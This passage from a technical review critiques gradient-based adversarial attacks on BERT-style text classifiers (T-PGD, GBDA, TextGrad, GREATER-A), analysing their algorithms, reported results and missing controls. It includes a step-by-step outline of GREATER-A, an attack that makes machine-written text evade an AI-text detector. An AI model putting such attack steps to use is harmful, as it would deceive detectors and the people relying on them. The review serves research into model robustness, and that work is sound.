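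### Reading words back out of the model

BERT learns to fill gaps in text during its original training. Its masked-language-model head predicts a missing word by taking the hidden state at that position and scoring every token in the vocabulary. Yuan and colleagues describe the head as a single linear layer, but *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?* (Kao, Wu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a classifier with its own hidden layer. T-PGD applies the head at every position to convert the hidden states into tokens.

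The head is trained only on the hidden states of BERT's last layer. Kao and colleagues gave it the states of earlier layers and found that it could still recover most of the sentence. For most of the models they tested, it correctly recovered more than 80% of the tokens from the middle layers. BERT-large was an exception, and so were the raw embeddings, which no layer has processed. From the raw embeddings, the head turned "it's a bittersweet and lyrical mix of elements" into a string containing "bittersweettrix lyrical mixfine elements", while from layers 8 and 9 it recovered the sentence. This is a good reason to decode from a layer inside the network rather than directly from the embeddings.

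The evidence is weaker for perturbed text. Kao and colleagues tested unperturbed sentences, and they couldn't explain why the reconstruction worked. T-PGD gives the head hidden states computed from vectors that don't correspond to any real word. Yuan and colleagues argue that the head can interpret any point in the hidden space. The head will return a token for any point, but the token isn't necessarily a sensible one.

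The head can also change words when there is no attack. In the same example from Kao and colleagues, the last layer gave "sad" in place of the beginning of "bittersweet". In a test of sentiment attacks, a decoding error like that could look like a successful substitution. So when a word changes under T-PGD, the cause may be the gradient, the mask, the noise or the decoder.

Unlike looking up the nearest word embedding, decoding from a hidden layer can change words other than the one whose embedding moved, because the hidden state at each position depends on the whole sentence. The number of tokens stays the same because the head returns exactly one token per position.

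To choose the layer m, Yuan and colleagues attacked a BERT victim on 100 examples from each dataset and measured the USE similarity after decoding from different layers. Deeper layers gave higher similarity but fewer successful attacks. Among the layers with a similarity of at least 0.8, they chose the one with the lowest similarity. This was layer 10 for film reviews (SST-2), layer 11 for pairs of sentences (MNLI) and layer 7 for AG's News. The choice of m changes only the input to the head. It doesn't affect the gradient of the classification loss, which runs through the whole network wherever the split is.

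The proxy is a fine-tuned model, and Kao and colleagues found that fine-tuning leaves most layers intact but affects the reconstruction from the last few. Layers 10 and 11 are near the end of the standard 12-layer BERT.

### The reconstruction loss

Yuan and colleagues add a term to the loss to keep the decoded text close to the original:

L = L₁ + βL₂

L₁ is the proxy's ordinary classification loss. L₂ is the reconstruction loss, which is low when the head gives the original tokens a high probability. The attack moves in the direction that raises L. It needs L₁ to go up and L₂ to go down, so β has to be negative. The gradient is then

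g = ∇L₁ − |β|∇L₂

The two parts often conflict, because fooling the victim requires changing at least one token, while the L₂ term favors returning the original at every position. The reconstruction loss for one token is the negative logarithm of its probability. If this probability falls from 0.99 to 0.50, L₂ rises from 0.01 to 0.69. With β = −1, this change raises the total loss only if it adds more than 0.68 to L₁. The L₂ term therefore discourages changes that barely affect the classification, but still allows changes to words that matter a lot to the classifier. This should lead to fewer substitutions, and in the ablations the term did improve the sentences but lowered the success rate somewhat.

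The algorithm updates only the perturbation, not the decoder, so L₂ pushes the vectors towards places where the existing head still predicts the original words. L₂ acts as a kind of distance penalty, like the one implicit in the nearest-word rule of Behjati and colleagues, but it depends on the decoder's confidence instead of distance. A vector could move a long way through embedding space with little penalty if the head still predicted the original word, so a low L₂ doesn't mean that the vector has stayed where the classification loss is nearly linear.

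### Why the search keeps the perturbed vector

If a candidate fails, T-PGD takes its next step from the perturbed embedding, not from the embedding of the decoded word. In the diagram, after the attempt with c fails at the point t₃, the next step starts from t₃. Yuan and colleagues say this preserves the accumulated gradient information.

As in the worked example, an attack that went back to the decoded word's embedding would lose every step too short to change the word. A restart does lose these steps, because it goes back to e₀.

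The drawback is the decoding error in that example. The gradient measures how the loss changes at t₃, but the victim model receives c. Running c's embedding through the proxy may not even produce the hidden state that was decoded as c. Zhu and colleagues note that an attacker who can alter embeddings freely is strictly stronger than one who has to write real text.

T-PGD queries the victim model to catch candidates that fail for this reason. This forward check returns only a label, which T-PGD doesn't use to compute the gradient, so a failed query doesn't change how the search continues.

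### What ε limits

In ordinary PGD on embeddings, the original embedding X stays fixed and δ is the total displacement from it. The model's input is X + δ. The projection limits the length of δ to ε, so the input stays within ε of X. Zhu and colleagues use PGD in this way, and Yuan and colleagues set out to solve an optimisation problem of the same form.

Step 4 of their algorithm instead adds δ to the embeddings from the previous step, which already contain all the earlier perturbations. This makes δ an increment, so ε limits the length of each increment, not the total distance from the original. After i increments, the embeddings may be as far as i × ε from the original. The formula is unlikely to be a typesetting error, because Yuan and colleagues describe the step the same way in their prose, and the June 2023 preprint has the same formula.

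The description of the projection is also ambiguous. A projection normally shortens any vector longer than ε to length ε. Yuan and colleagues instead say that it "performs a re-initialization" when δ leaves the ε-neighbourhood of the original embedding. "Re-initialization" suggests that the attack discards δ and draws a new one, while the mention of the original embedding suggests that δ is the total displacement after all.

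These differences greatly affect how far the embeddings end up from the originals. Suppose that the gradient always points the same way, α is 0.1, ε is 0.5, and there is no starting noise. The table gives the distance after 5, 10 and 100 updates, where "reset" means that δ goes back to zero.

| Meaning of δ | When δ gets too long | 5 updates | 10 updates | 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total displacement | shorten to ε | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
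| Total displacement | reset | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Increment | shorten to ε | 1.5 | 4.0 | 49.0 |
| Increment | reset | 1.5 | 2.5 | 25.0 |

Real gradients change direction, so the actual distances would probably be shorter. But if δ is an increment, only the reconstruction loss in the algorithm keeps the vector near the original sentence. The efficiency experiments allowed between 100 and 2,000 steps per restart, and at 2,000 steps the limit rises to 2,000ε.

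Even when ε does limit the total, it applies to the whole sentence, so one word may use up all of ε while the others do not move. Li and Qiu (2020), in *TAVAT*, object to this kind of limit in adversarial training because it ignores differences between tokens, and they add a constraint for each token.

### Small steps through a loss that isn't linear

Treating δ as an increment also weakens the case for trusting the linear estimate at each step. In ordinary PGD, a move that the projection doesn't alter has length α and follows the gradient at the current point, so its linearisation error is at most ½Mα², where M is again the maximum curvature. With increments, δ grows from move to move until it reaches length ε, and the bound rises to ½Mε², which is 25 times as high for the values in the table.

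The direction of the move changes too, because δ still contains the earlier gradients. In the worked example, with α = 0.5, ε = 1 and no noise, the vector is at (1.27, 0.78) after two moves, and the gradient there is (−0.53, 1). The loss would rise fastest if the first coordinate decreased, but the next move increases that coordinate by 0.50 because the two earlier gradients outweigh the new one. Some image attacks deliberately carry momentum from step to step, which can help. But Yuan and colleagues present T-PGD as an application of PGD and justify it on the grounds that each step is small.

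Suppose instead that the formula is a slip and the experiments used ordinary PGD. Each step is then only as long as α, so there is good reason to trust a linear estimate of the loss within that step, but this doesn't make the loss linear along the whole path. If the loss were linear throughout the permitted region, the gradient would point the same way everywhere, and the small steps would follow a straight line to the point that a single step of length ε would reach. Recomputing the gradient would gain nothing, although decoding at several points along the line could still help the attack.

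The detour to c happens only because the gradient changes on the way, so the loss is curved over that distance. The diagram therefore shows an attack crossing a non-linear region in steps short enough for each gradient to be a reasonable guide to the next move. Yuan and colleagues say that their method avoids breaking the assumption of local linearity. That is plausible for a single step if α is small enough, but the original gradient may still be just as inaccurate at c.

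Whether a step is small enough for the linear estimate to be trusted depends on the sizes of α and ε relative to the distances between word embeddings and the curvature of the loss. The paper gives neither value, even in its appendices, so readers can't calculate from it how far a sentence moves in one step or how that compares with the distance to another word. The code release by Yuan and colleagues refers readers to a notebook for the hyperparameters.

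## T-PGD: what its experiments show

Yuan and colleagues tested T-PGD on film reviews from SST-2, news stories from AG's News and sentence pairs from MNLI. For each MNLI pair, a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. From each dataset they sampled 1,000 texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. They attacked BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019 that they had fine-tuned as classifiers. The results therefore describe BERT-era classifiers on short texts, which average 16.5 tokens in SST-2 and 39.3 in AG's News.

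In the main experiment, the BERT proxy was trained on the same data as the victim. When the victim was also BERT, the gradients therefore came from a near copy of it. Four of the five rival attacks received more information from the victim than T-PGD did, because they received its confidence scores as well as its labels. Of these four, PWWS and TextFooler swap in synonyms, PSO searches combinations of substitutes with a swarm algorithm, and BERT-Attack takes its substitutes from BERT's predictions. The fifth rival, GBDA, adjusts word probabilities by gradient and receives only labels from the victim.

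The table gives the results against the BERT victim. "PPL" is the average increase in perplexity, as measured by GPT-2.

| Attack | SST-2 ASR | USE | PPL | MNLI ASR | USE | PPL | AG's News ASR | USE | PPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 75.12 | 0.83 | +534 | 75.12 | 0.83 | +517 | 65.46 | 0.84 | +394 |
| TextFooler | 85.36 | 0.81 | +480 | 72.34 | 0.83 | +781 | 88.71 | 0.81 | +454 |
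| PSO | 85.60 | 0.75 | +501 | 75.85 | 0.80 | +481 | 66.22 | 0.79 | +539 |
| BERT-Attack | 90.36 | 0.81 | +379 | 87.68 | 0.87 | +484 | 81.25 | 0.84 | +431 |
| GBDA | 57.19 | 0.64 | +186 | 61.28 | 0.67 | +265 | 77.66 | 0.69 | +86 |
| T-PGD | 97.00 | 0.92 | +344 | 93.96 | 0.92 | +297 | 94.47 | 0.75 | +625 |

T-PGD had the highest attack success rate in all twelve pairings of four victim models with three datasets, and the highest USE similarity in eleven. This is a strong result for an attack with access only to labels.

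The exception on similarity is AG's News with BERT as the victim, where T-PGD scored 0.75 and also had the largest perplexity increase of any attack. This is surprising because the proxy and the victim have the same architecture. Against RoBERTa on the same dataset, T-PGD succeeded 99.30% of the time with a similarity of 0.87. The 0.75 is also lower than in the pilot tests on the same dataset and victim, where the chosen decoding layer scored at least 0.8. Yuan and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

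### How big is the lead?

On SST-2, T-PGD's lead over the best rival depends on the victim. It is 6.64 percentage points against BERT, 1.22 against RoBERTa, 1.16 against ALBERT and 0.03 against XLNet, where T-PGD scored 97.29% and BERT-Attack 97.26%. If each figure covers about 1,000 texts, the standard error of the difference is roughly one point for the first three victims, and 0.03 points is less than one text. The only clear win is therefore against BERT, the victim that shares the proxy's architecture. A text-by-text comparison might separate T-PGD from the best rival on the other victims, but it can't be done with the published averages.

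T-PGD's leads are larger on the longer texts, ranging from 3.29 to 8.93 points on MNLI and from 2.55 to 16.72 on AG's News. The largest lead is against RoBERTa, so a matching proxy can't fully explain these results.

All of these figures come from a single run. A success rate over 1,000 texts has to be a multiple of 0.1%, so 97.29% must have a different denominator. Some of the other attacks' figures on MNLI look like copying errors. PWWS has a success rate of 75.12% against BERT and 75.10% against XLNet, with identical similarity and grammar scores, and its perplexity increases, 516.95 and 316.95, differ only in the first digit. PSO has the same pattern, with perplexity increases of 481.43 and 381.43. PWWS also has the same success rate and similarity against BERT on SST-2 as on MNLI. These apparent errors don't change T-PGD's own figures, but they make some of the comparisons on MNLI less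 trustworthy.

The paper also gives a second set of results for BERT on SST-2, as the baseline for an adversarial training experiment. In this set, T-PGD succeeds 92.22% of the time, down from 97.00% in the first, and BERT-Attack 86.55%, down from 90.36%. T-PGD still leads by 5.67 points, but its own success rate differs by 4.78 points between the two sets, which is almost as large as that lead.

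In that experiment, Yuan and colleagues added T-PGD's texts to BERT's training data. T-PGD's success rate fell to 83.78%, and PSO's fell from 82.03% to 73.34%. The other attacks' success rates barely changed, with TextFooler's rising by about a point. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary texts rose from 89.90% to 90.48%, or about ten reviews on a test set of 1,800.

### What human judges made of the texts

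To check whether the altered texts kept their meaning, Yuan and colleagues shuffled together 100 original SST-2 sentences, 100 sentences from BERT-Attack and 100 from T-PGD. Three people, who didn't know where any sentence came from, labelled the sentiment of all 300 and rated their grammar and fluency from 1 to 5.

| Source | Share of labels matching the original | Grammar and fluency |
|---|---|---|
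| Original sentences | 0.92 | 4.63 |
| T-PGD | 0.68 | 3.52 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.48 | 3.41 |

Yuan and colleagues read the 0.68 as evidence that T-PGD keeps the meaning better than BERT-Attack. It probably does, since the gap of 0.20 is nearly three standard errors if the sentences are independent. But 0.68 is well below 0.92. In nearly a third of the judgments on T-PGD's sentences, the person disagreed with the original label, as the classifier did. With only two labels, guessing would score 0.50, so the judges did no better than chance on BERT-Attack's sentences.

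How many successes does that leave? Suppose a share k of the altered sentences kept their sentiment, and judges labelled those as accurately as the originals. If all the other sentences clearly reversed their sentiment, judges would give them the original label only 8% of the time, so

0.92k + 0.08(1 − k) = 0.68

and k is 0.71. If the other sentences instead became so muddled that judges had to guess, the 0.08 becomes 0.50 and k falls to 0.43. Applied to the headline success rate of 97% against BERT, this leaves between about 42% and 69% of attacks that fooled the classifier and kept the sentiment. The same sums give between 0% and 43% for BERT-Attack. These are rough figures, because the paper doesn't specify which victim the judged sentences had fooled. T-PGD still comes out ahead of BERT-Attack, but neither is anywhere near 90%.

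A separate test suggests that muddled text is a large part of the problem, at least for BERT-Attack. Yuan and colleagues gave RoBERTa the SST-2 texts that each attack had produced against BERT. BERT-Attack's texts fooled RoBERTa only 11.02% of the time. If half of them had reversed their sentiment, a classifier with 94.2% accuracy should have changed its label much more often. It seems more likely that many of the sentences no longer made much sense to a person, while RoBERTa could still detect the original sentiment from the remaining words. T-PGD's texts fooled RoBERTa 45.29% of the time, about as often as PSO's (44.73%). That figure is ambiguous too, because a text whose meaning had reversed would also count as a successful transfer.

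The fluency ratings clearly show that both attacks make sentences less fluent, but they are very weak evidence about which attack produces more fluent text. The difference between 3.52 and 3.41 is 0.11 on a five-point scale, and the paper doesn't report how much the ratings vary. If they vary by about one point from sentence to sentence, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14.

The appendix gives examples of the attacks behind the averages. One successful attack turns "the movie bounces all over the map" into "the movie bounce & all over & map". Another changes "a high school film project" to "a unique school film project", which arguably makes a dismissive review kinder. In an MNLI example, the only change is from a full stop to an inverted exclamation mark. An attack should find this kind of failure, because no reader would change their answer over the punctuation.

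### What the automatic scores miss

T-PGD scored higher than BERT-Attack on SST-2 in both USE similarity and the judges' ratings. But its USE score was 0.92, which looks like near-perfect preservation of meaning, while the judges' score was only 0.68. Anyone who used USE similarity to decide which attacks had really succeeded would accept far too many.

T-PGD also has a built-in advantage on this measure. USE similarity filters its candidates and helped set its decoding layer, so a high average is partly a result of that selection. The human test is better evidence because the attack had no access to the judges, but it covers only SST-2, not MNLI or AG's News, where the leads are larger.

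GBDA increases perplexity less than T-PGD in ten of the twelve pairings, so it is usually the more fluent attack by this measure. But it also has the lowest similarity in every pairing, and against XLNet on SST-2 it changed 44.98% of the words, compared with 14.84% for T-PGD. GBDA may be producing smoother sentences that have little to do with the originals. Yuan and colleagues write that T-PGD has the lowest perplexity on MNLI and AG's News, but their table shows a lower increase for GBDA in six of those eight pairings.

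The average perplexity increase can also depend on a handful of texts, because perplexity is an exponential. For BERT-Attack against XLNet on MNLI, the reported average is 10,956.63, while its other MNLI averages are between 456 and 605. Either a few texts had enormous values or the figure is a typo. A median would have been easier to interpret.

Yuan and colleagues observe that T-PGD's texts get better as they get longer, and attribute this to a broader embedding space with better solutions in it. A simpler possible explanation is that one bad substitution raises perplexity less in a longer text. If a substitution makes one token 10,000 times less likely and leaves the probabilities of the others unchanged, it multiplies the perplexity by about 1.75 in a sentence of 16.5 tokens, but only by about 1.26 in a text of 39.3 tokens. USE similarity probably has a similar tendency, because one word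 contributes less to the vector for a longer text.

Yuan and colleagues counted grammatical errors with LanguageTool, an automatic checker. On MNLI, T-PGD's texts had about one error fewer than the originals against three of the four victim models. At least some of this gain may come from how the decoder writes out punctuation rather than better grammar. In two of the appendix examples, the original has a space before the final full stop and the altered text doesn't, which a checker that flags such spaces would record as an improvement.

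### Taking the method apart

Several tests on SST-2 remove one component of T-PGD at a time. These are the results against BERT.

| Version | ASR | USE similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full T-PGD | 97.00 | 0.92 |
| Without the random mask | 92.20 | 0.91 |
| Without the reconstruction loss (β = 0) | 100 | 0.79 |
| Random noise in place of gradients | 47.48 | 0.79 |

Without the mask, T-PGD's lead over BERT-Attack shrinks by 4.8 points, from 6.64 to 1.84, which is within about one and a half standard errors. Most of T-PGD's clearest win on SST-2 therefore depends on hiding one random word and letting BERT fill the gap, which is unrelated to step size.

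The most informative of these tests replaced the gradient-based perturbations with random noise that had the same mean and variance but no useful direction. The attack still succeeded 47.48% of the time against BERT, and between 49.94% and 56.59% of the time against the other three victim models. About half of the texts therefore change their label when the attack adds random noise to the embeddings and decodes the result. The mask, the decoder's own mistakes and the large number of attempts could contribute to this. Using the gradient raises the success rate by between 38 and 50 percentage points.

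The noise test doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of direction. If the attack draws fresh noise at every step, the moves partly cancel. After 100 steps of equal length, the vector is typically only about 10 step lengths from its start, while gradient steps that keep pointing the same way could take it up to 100. Noise also disturbs every token about equally, whereas a gradient can concentrate on the few that most affect the classifier's output. Replacing the gradient with noise also removes the reconstruction loss from the updates, since that loss acts only through the gradient.

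With gradients but without the reconstruction loss, the similarity against BERT was 0.79, the same as with random noise. Against RoBERTa and ALBERT, the version without the loss did slightly better than noise, and against XLNet slightly worse. Small gradient steps alone therefore gave little or no advantage in similarity over random noise. The full method's scores of 0.89 to 0.92 seem to come mainly from the reconstruction loss, which keeps the decoder close to the original words. Yuan and colleagues also credit this loss for the quality of their texts. Removing it raised the perplexity increase against BERT from 344 to 876 and the number of added grammar errors from 0.62 to 1.45.

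Raising the weight on the reconstruction loss steadily lowers the success rate. Similarity rises at first, as expected, but then falls. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the weight shouldn't be too large, but they don't explain the fall. One possible cause is the fixed step length. Once the decoder returns nearly the original text, the reconstruction loss can't fall much further, but each update is as long as before and may overshoot.

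### More steps, more attempts

Against XLNet on SST-2, T-PGD had a success rate of 97.29% and used an average of 211.20 queries per text. With a cap of 500 steps, it averaged 89.91 queries and its success rate fell to 89.27%. TextFooler's results were about the same, at 89.17% with 97.14 queries. BERT-Attack reached 97.26%, eight points above the capped T-PGD, with only 66.82 queries. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the label-only setting makes T-PGD's task harder.

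The query count also leaves out most of T-PGD's computation, so it is a poor measure of how much searching the attack did. Every step needs a forward and a backward pass through the proxy, plus a similarity check, whether or not the attack queries the victim. By the earlier rule of thumb, 500 steps take about as much computation as 1,500 forward passes through the proxy. Doing more computation to make fewer queries may be sensible for an attacker who has a good graphics card and faces a victim that charges per query.

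Raising the cap lets the attack travel farther, decode more candidate texts and try more of them on the victim, but the steps stay the same size. The gain from 89% to 97% therefore doesn't show whether smaller steps help. To test step size, an experiment would have to divide the same distance into more steps while holding the number of candidates constant.

### Why the proxy results complicate the argument

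Yuan and colleagues also tested proxies trained on different reviews than the victim was. The attack's success rate against BERT on SST-2 was 93.30% with a proxy trained on IMDB film reviews and 96.40% with one trained on Amazon reviews, compared with 97.00% when the proxy and victim were trained on the same data. Similarity stayed at 0.90 or above.

T-PGD can take its gradients from a proxy trained on shopping reviews and lose less than a point. This helps the attacker, but it casts doubt on the claim that T-PGD works because each of its linear estimates is accurate. The proxy's gradient estimates how the proxy's loss will change. Even if that loss were perfectly linear, the estimate could be wrong about the victim, which is a different model. Small steps reduce the linearisation error but not this mismatch. Since the attack evidently tolerates a good deal of error in its gradients, it might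 also tolerate the error of a longer step.

### The control that is missing

None of these experiments compares small steps with one-shot gradient word substitution. The main table omits HotFlip, as well as the attacks by Cheng and colleagues, Behjati and colleagues, and Xu and Du that the paper criticises. Four of the five attacks that T-PGD is compared with don't use gradients. The fifth, GBDA, also makes many small gradient updates, so taking small steps can't explain why T-PGD beats it by 40 points against BERT on SST-2.

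The appendices of the June 2023 preprint, which cover the adversarial training, the mask test and the example texts, don't supply the missing evidence either. Yuan and colleagues could also have measured the linearisation error with little computation. For each successful substitution, one backward pass at the original text gives the first-order estimate, and one forward pass on the text with only that word changed gives the true change in the proxy's loss. Plotting the estimate against the true change, with the distance between the two words' embeddings marked, would show whether the estimate breaks down for real words.

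The most useful control would change only T-PGD's gradient recomputation. It would compute one gradient at the start, move the embeddings in a straight line along it, and decode at as many points as the full version does, with the same mask, decoder, reconstruction loss and query limit. If this version also reached 97%, fresh gradients would have contributed nothing to the success rate, whereas a result of only 60% would be strong evidence for the small-step argument. A second control could test the full jump itself by using HotFlip's ranking to propose real words, with the same number of queries.

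Without these, the closest available evidence is the noise test, which shows that following the gradient works better than moving at random. HotFlip also follows a gradient, so the test doesn't show whether T-PGD's small steps work better than HotFlip's one-shot substitution.

### A second set of results, from 2025

In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran T-PGD against a different kind of classifier, a detector of text written by a language model. The attacker alters machine-written text until the detector classifies it as human-written. The detector was a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, so it still belongs to the BERT era.

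T-PGD did much worse here than in the original paper.

| Attack | ASR | USE similarity | Words changed | Perplexity increase | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 61.45 | 0.95 | 4.71% | 38 | 1,198 |
| TextFooler | 72.29 | 0.93 | 6.26% | 47 | 691 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.49 | 0.94 | 5.79% | 36 | 412 |
| T-PGD | 49.90 | 0.82 | 38.01% | 181 | 355 |
| GREATER-A | 96.58 | 0.95 | 7.26% | 35 | 63 |

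Here, T-PGD succeeds less often than PWWS, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, changes far more words, and leaves the text less fluent and less similar to the original. On SST-2 it did better than the other three on all of these measures. However, it uses the fewest queries of the four here, whereas it used the most against XLNet on SST-2.

This isn't a strict replication, because the task and the victim are different, and Li and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, GREATER-A. One result also suggests that T-PGD could have performed better. Its success rate was 62.40% when it could query only a substitute model, but 49.90% when it had feedback from the detector. Extra information about the victim shouldn't make an attack worse, so the two versions probably differed in some other way, perhaps in when they stopped. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat 97% as a general property of the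 method.

The same paper tested T-PGD on detectors with various defences. TAVAT, Li and Qiu's method of training a model to resist small perturbations of its embeddings, lowered T-PGD's success rate only from 49.90% to 45.58%. A larger drop would be expected if T-PGD's texts stayed close to the original embeddings, but changing 38% of the words probably moves them well outside the region the training covers. CERT-ED, which trains on altered texts instead of altered vectors, cut the rate to 8.52%.

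GREATER-A itself is interesting because it takes only one gradient step for each token it attacks, and then uses a language-model head to turn the result back into words, much as T-PGD does. It works as follows:

1. A small scoring network picks out the tokens that matter most to the detector.
2. The attack adds a little random noise to the embedding of such a token, computes one gradient on a substitute model, and moves the embedding a fixed distance in that direction.
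3. The language-model head lists the most probable tokens for that position, and the attack keeps those with the same part of speech as the original.
4. It puts the best candidate into the text, queries the detector, and moves on to the next token if the attack hasn't succeeded yet.
5. Once it succeeds, it tries to restore the original tokens one at a time, and keeps each restoration that doesn't undo the success.

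One short step is enough for GREATER-A because it can take the next token in the head's ranked list, presumably leaving out the original. T-PGD has to keep taking steps until the head's top-ranked token changes.

GREATER-A's success rate of 96.58% shows that an attack can decode perturbed embeddings and do very well without accumulating many small steps. Whether one step is as good as many remains unclear, because GREATER-A and T-PGD differ in almost everything else. Unlike T-PGD, GREATER-A concentrates on important tokens, gets feedback after each replacement and removes unnecessary changes. Removing those changes could by itself account for much of the difference in the number of words changed.

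GREATER-A also computes its gradient from an unusual quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, instead of the loss on the correct label. This divergence measures how far the substitute model's output has moved from its output on the original text. At the original embedding the divergence is zero, its minimum, so its gradient is also zero and a first-order estimate would predict no change from any move. This is why the attack starts by adding noise. Close to the original, the gradient it then computes depends on the curvature of the divergence. So GREATER-A, the closest published method to a one-step version of T-PGD, takes its direction from the second-order term, which the usual linear estimate leaves out.

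## GBDA and TextGrad: small steps over word probabilities

T-PGD lets the embeddings move anywhere and relies on a decoder to turn them back into words. An attacker can instead keep a list of real words for each position and change only their probabilities. If "good" has a probability of 0.7 and "fine" 0.3, the model's input at that position is 0.7 times the embedding of "good" plus 0.3 times the embedding of "fine". The attacker can change these weights by any amount, so can use gradients as usual. At the end, the attack draws a word according to the weights. This is a simple way to get back to text, but the model can respond quite differently to the drawn word than to the mixture.

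### GBDA: a score for every word in the vocabulary

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced the Gradient-based Distributional Attack, or GBDA. At every position it stores a score Θ for each word in the vocabulary, which comes to about 1.2 million scores for a text of 40 tokens and a vocabulary of 30,522. During the search, it turns the scores at each position into weights with the Gumbel-softmax distribution:

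p_j = exp((Θ_j + γ_j)/T) / Σ_k exp((Θ_k + γ_k)/T)

Here γ_j is random noise from the Gumbel distribution, drawn separately for each word, and T is a temperature. If the noisy scores of three words are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.98, 0.02 and almost 0 at T = 0.25. As T approaches zero, the weight of the word with the highest noisy score approaches 1. The probability that a given word has the highest score is its ordinary softmax probability. At any T above zero, the weights change smoothly with Θ, so the attack can compute gradients.

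GBDA lowers a loss with three terms. The margin term is the classifier's score for the correct label, minus its highest score for any other label, plus a constant κ. It has a floor of zero, which it reaches once a wrong label leads by κ. The fluency term is the negative log-likelihood of the text under a language model, without the division by length used in perplexity. The similarity term is 1 minus BERTScore, which uses contextual vectors to match each original token to its closest counterpart in the altered text. All three terms accept mixtures as input.

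Some algebra connects this attack to HotFlip. Call the mixture's embedding ẽ, and let g be the gradient of the margin loss there. The derivative for one word's score is then

∂L/∂Θ_j = (p_j / T) × g · (e_j − ẽ)

The last factor is the first-order estimate of a move from the mixture all the way to word j. While the mixture is close to the original word, this is nearly the same full-jump estimate that HotFlip uses to rank substitutions. But GBDA changes the scores only slightly before it recomputes the estimates from the new mixture.

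The original word starts with a score of 12 or 15 and every other word with 0. Guo and colleagues update the scores with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the recent size of the gradients, at a learning rate of 0.3. A score therefore moves by about 0.3 per update as long as its gradient keeps the same sign. If the original word's score falls while another word's rises, a gap of 12 closes in about 20 updates and a gap of 15 in about 25. GBDA makes 100 updates. After only one, the original word would still have by far the highest score, so a fair one-step version would need a much longer step.

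The scores change in small steps, but the embeddings can jump a long way from one draw to the next. With a vocabulary of 30,522, a starting score of 12 gives the original word a probability of 0.84. In the other 16% of draws, the noise gives some other random word the highest score, and the classifier receives a mixture in which that word has the largest weight. With a starting score of 15, this happens in 0.9% of draws.

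After the last update, GBDA draws a real word for every position. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text may fail to fool the model even when the optimised loss is low, so they draw up to 100 texts, run the model on each one, and stop when one fools it. The attack can therefore succeed even when most draws fail. If each draw had only a 3% chance of fooling the model, at least one of 100 draws would do so 95% of the time.

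### How well GBDA worked

Guo and colleagues attacked classifiers built on GPT-2, BERT and the multilingual model XLM, using 1,000 test texts per task. They also optimised the scores on GPT-2 and tried up to 1,000 draws on BERT, using only BERT's labels. The table gives the results for BERT on AG News, Yelp and IMDB, with success rates calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attack on BERT | AG News ASR | USE | Yelp ASR | USE | IMDB ASR | USE |
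|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, gradients from BERT | 97.4 | 0.82 | 95.2 | 0.92 | 96.8 | 0.92 |
| GBDA, gradients from GPT-2 | 90.7 | 0.69 | 97.3 | 0.83 | 90.9 | 0.92 |
| BERT-Attack | 88.9 | 0.63 | 94.8 | 0.77 | 87.7 | 0.86 |

On these datasets, the transferred GBDA attack beat BERT-Attack on both measures and used fewer queries (107 against 213 on AG News). On Yelp it even succeeded slightly more often than the version that used BERT's own gradients, I suspect because it could make ten times as many draws.

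The published results don't separate the gradient's contribution from that of the random draws. Guo and colleagues vary the weight on similarity and find that a lower weight makes the attack transfer more easily but changes the text more aggressively. They also show example texts with and without the fluency term, and those without it contain fragments such as "accessrage negotiations". But they don't vary the number of updates or test a single-step version. Drawing texts before any update would have been a useful control, because with a starting score of 12, a 40-token text already has about six random substitutions per draw.

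Some of the successes are also doubtful. In one MNLI example, GBDA changes "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration" to "There is varying assigned value", and the classifier switches from contradiction to entailment. The first sentence of the pair mentions pesticide limits "where available", so entailment is arguably the correct label after the change.

GBDA did worse in later tests, including those by Yuan and colleagues. In *TEXTGRAD*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) ran it with BERT's gradients and got 70.28% on AG News, compared with 97.4% in the original paper. They set the similarity weight to 200, the top of the range Guo and colleagues had searched, because lower weights gave very poor text. The high weight may explain much of the drop.

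### TextGrad: which positions, and which words

Hou and colleagues wanted a text attack that worked like PGD on images but needed less computation than GBDA. Their attack, TextGrad, limits each position to 50 candidates, which a masked language model proposes from the original sentence. It excludes stop words, word fragments and antonyms listed in WordNet.

TextGrad uses two sets of variables. For each position i, zᵢ is 1 if the attack changes the token there and 0 if it doesn't. For each candidate j at that position, uᵢⱼ is 1 for the one chosen word and 0 for the others. At most k positions may change. TextGrad relaxes both sets to values between 0 and 1, which it can treat as probabilities. The z values must still sum to at most k, and the u values at each position must sum to 1.

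Each of its 20 iterations works as follows:

1. Draw 20 real texts, using z to decide which positions change and u to decide which words go there.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack loss with respect to z and u for each text, and average the results.
3. Divide each averaged gradient by its length and take a step of 0.8 times the result.
4. Project z and u back to the permitted values.

The attack loss is a margin loss with κ = 0, so it contributes no gradient once the text fools the classifier. TextGrad adds a fluency term that sums the increase in the masked language model's loss from each possible swap, weighted by the swap's probability. Because the term scores each swap separately, it can't penalize two words that are fine alone but clash with each other.

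After the last iteration, TextGrad draws 20 texts and keeps the successful text with the lowest perplexity. If none succeeds, it restarts from different starting values, up to ten times.

The earlier example, where the attacker wants to raise L(x, y) = 2x + y − x², can illustrate one update. The candidates for one position are a = (0, 0), b = (3, 0) and c = (1, 1), each with probability 1/3. The gradients of L at these words are (2, 1), (−4, 1) and (0, 1). If the draws match the probabilities, the average gradient is (−0.67, 1). Its dot products with the three embeddings are 0, −2 and 0.33, which form a vector of length 2.03. Scaling this vector to length 0.8 gives the step.

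| | a | b | c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Step | 0 | −0.79 | +0.13 | |
| After the step | 0.33 | −0.46 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| After the projection | 0.43 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 |

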